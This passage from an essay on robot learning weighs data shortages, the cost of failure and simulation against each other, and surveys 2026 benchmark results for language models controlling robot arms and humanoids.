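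Another explanation is that a useful robot needs many abilities at once. Newman lists good hands, planning, vision and knowledge of the household, such as where the owner keeps supplies. A weakness in any one can spoil a task, so improving one may bring little visible progress until the others improve too.

Robots are also unlikely to become cheaper as fast as computers have. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that the price of machines that move real loads might fall to a quarter of what it is now, at best. But the robot's price may not be what makes practice expensive. A $100,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs $5 an hour, which is less than the wages of the person who resets its scenes. Cutting the robot's price to a quarter would save less than $4 an hour.

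### Will more data be enough?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Some robot companies are relying on this idea. Brooks reports that Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoids largely on videos of people doing everyday tasks.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that the public or investors will wait long enough. He proposes combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as geometry, motion planning and control formulas. Engineers can test and repair each part separately. The combination can make a robot reliable enough to collect data while it works, as Waymo's and Ambi Robotics' machines do. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people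 help when this happens.

Brooks also questions whether the earlier successes support Sutton's lesson. For example, engineers drew on studies of animal vision to build in the structure that lets image-recognition networks recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. A supporter of scaling could reply that the networks learned almost everything else themselves, and that wrist cameras may be the right built-in structure for robots.

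Holson's experience gives both sides some support. More demonstrations solved tasks that had seemed to need better sensors. But Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling new situations seems to take about ten times as much data. After three such steps, one day of data collection would become nearly three years.

In the near term, the evidence favours combining learning with engineering. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a test in which twelve leading AI models wrote programs for robots. None matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did much better when a separately trained controller handled the movements. These results show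 that engineering helped the models of the time, but they don't show whether later models will need it.

### Walking and cloth folding

Walking and cloth folding help to separate the explanations, because harm from failure would predict the opposite of what happened.

A humanoid that falls can break itself or hurt someone, yet walking has improved quickly. In AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that newer humanoids at the robot football competition RoboCup fell less often and no longer needed people following them around. He credits better hardware as well as new training methods. Most modern humanoids walk using controllers trained in simulation, where falls do no damage.

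Walking therefore shows that dangerous failures don't always make a skill slow to learn. They matter much less when a simulator can supply good practice. But we can't use walking to separate the effect of the cost of failure from that of missing data, because the simulator removed both problems.

Robots were late to learn to fold shirts, even though folding a shirt badly harms neither the shirt nor the robot. This suggests that damage is not the main obstacle. XDOF, a robotics company, recorded 143 valid attempts by various AI models to unfold a T-shirt before one succeeded in November 2026, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

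Holson, whom Brooks quotes, points out that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force, no feeling in the fingers and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Poor touch therefore doesn't explain the delay either. A shortage of useful practice explains it better. Simulators handle cloth badly, and a robot that moves at random will almost never fold a shirt, so it could fail harmlessly for months without learning anything. Folding improved when people recorded hundreds of demonstrations.

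Two other skills fit the same pattern:

| Skill | Harm from a real failure | Quality of simulators | Where useful practice came from | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | High | Good | Simulation | Fast |
| Picking objects from a bin | Low | Fairly good | Real attempts, then simulation | Fast |
| Folding cloth | Low | Poor | Demonstrations | Slow at first |
| Pouring liquids | Moderate to high | Poor | Little of any kind | Slow |

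Progress was fast where robots could make many informative attempts, real or simulated, though four skills are too few to prove a rule. If harm from failure alone determined the pace, robots would have learned to fold cloth sooner than to walk, because failing at folding does less harm.

The cost of failure still explains some of the missing data. Laboratories can't let a robot smash thousands of glasses or practise near children, so few recordings of such failures exist. The cost of failure explains much less of the shortage of data on handling cloth, because nobody needed to record the motor commands before there were robots.

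### Language models that steer robots

If a model that has learned from text, pictures and code can control a robot it has never practised with, robots may need fewer failures of their own to learn. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. The model produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth try.

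In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that such models could spread robot skills quickly, because any robot with an internet connection could use them without new hardware. However, Isola expects slow responses and unreliable control to remain problems for now.

Language models' ability to control robots improved rapidly during 2026. In July, Berman and colleagues found that language models choosing a robot arm's movements completed at most 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks. By September, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts at RoboDojo's simulated tasks. It ranked above all 40 policies on the public leaderboard, most of them built for robots, but it received written task descriptions that the other policies did not.

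Leet and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks were stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. The models made 20 attempts at each task, or more if the researchers tested them at several settings. They could take up to 40 actions per attempt and earned partial credit for the stages they reached.

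The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had an average score of 48.4%. Between July and October, the record score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval: 36.1 to 59.5 days). This is very fast progress, but the trend covers only four months and a few record-setting models. It also can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the score to about 97%.

Most of the score came from partial progress, and few attempts finished the task. Leet and colleagues think that allowing more actions would almost certainly help, since the models could usually identify the next step. But when the stronger models scored badly, it was usually because of a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping the safe shut too early or squeezing the pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Irreversible failures may therefore matter more as models get better at correcting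 ordinary mistakes. The bottles were also a problem because they were near the limit of the robot's reach. The models stood one upright in only 6 of 180 attempts, and never two.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did well with a simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model made five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten more attempts per task, each in a new scene. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into the washing machine.

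Results on other tests vary widely. In XDOF's test on real robots, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位. On Robots' Last Exam, which has ten scenes from real jobs, such as making coffee, both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored zero for physical handling, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

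### Can software knowledge replace physical failures?

The researchers who ran these tests didn't train the models to control robots, but the companies that built the models may have. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared the coding and robot-control scores of 21 language models. The two usually rise together, but GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots far better than its coding scores predict. Playground suspects that companies now train their models specifically for robots. If so, the newest models may already have learned from a great many simulated or real failures.

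Knowledge from software seems to replace some kinds of practice better than others. These are some of the success rates that Zhang and colleagues found in simulation:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best policy on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solving an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stacking blocks as instructed | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
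| Inserting tubes | 0% | 59% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 79% |

GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was understanding what to do, and worst on tasks that required precise contact. This difference may not last, because the best model's odds of beating a rival on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable progress, according to Playground.

A language model can also practise in a simulator without changing its network. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a model one demonstration of each of 50 simulated tasks. The model rehearsed, wrote notes about its mistakes and used the notes in new scenes. It succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best conventionally trained policy, which had 50 demonstrations per task. The notes also worked on a real two-armed robot after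 the model adapted them.

This method still depends on failures, but they happen in software. The simulator also reports why an attempt went wrong, which a real kitchen doesn't. Fang and colleagues say the practice world must respond to actions as the real one would and allow resets. Their notes describe the order of steps and where to grip each object, so they should still work if the simulated physics is slightly wrong. They would help less with a task that depends on exactly how a liquid or a wet handle behaves.

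Extra actions also help much more in simulation than in reality. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra successful demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of actions per attempt. Its success rate on RoboDojo's simulated tasks roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could correct its mistakes. On real robots, safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time largely prevented the model from using extra actions to succeed more often. It also couldn't reliably recover from serious or irreversible failures.

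Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing on real robots after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movement commands, some of which damaged equipment. This is direct evidence that failures can limit how much data researchers collect, even when the model already understands the task.

Speed and price matter too. Playground estimates that on the hardest tasks for RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model needs about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models decided what to do, but a real robot has to keep its balance while it waits.

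Short tests also reveal little about rare accidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's ten successes out of ten on the toy piano are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A simulator may leave out damage that builds up while the robot is barely moving. In the real-robot tests by Leet and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to choose its next action that an arm overheated from holding itself up, which ended the attempt.
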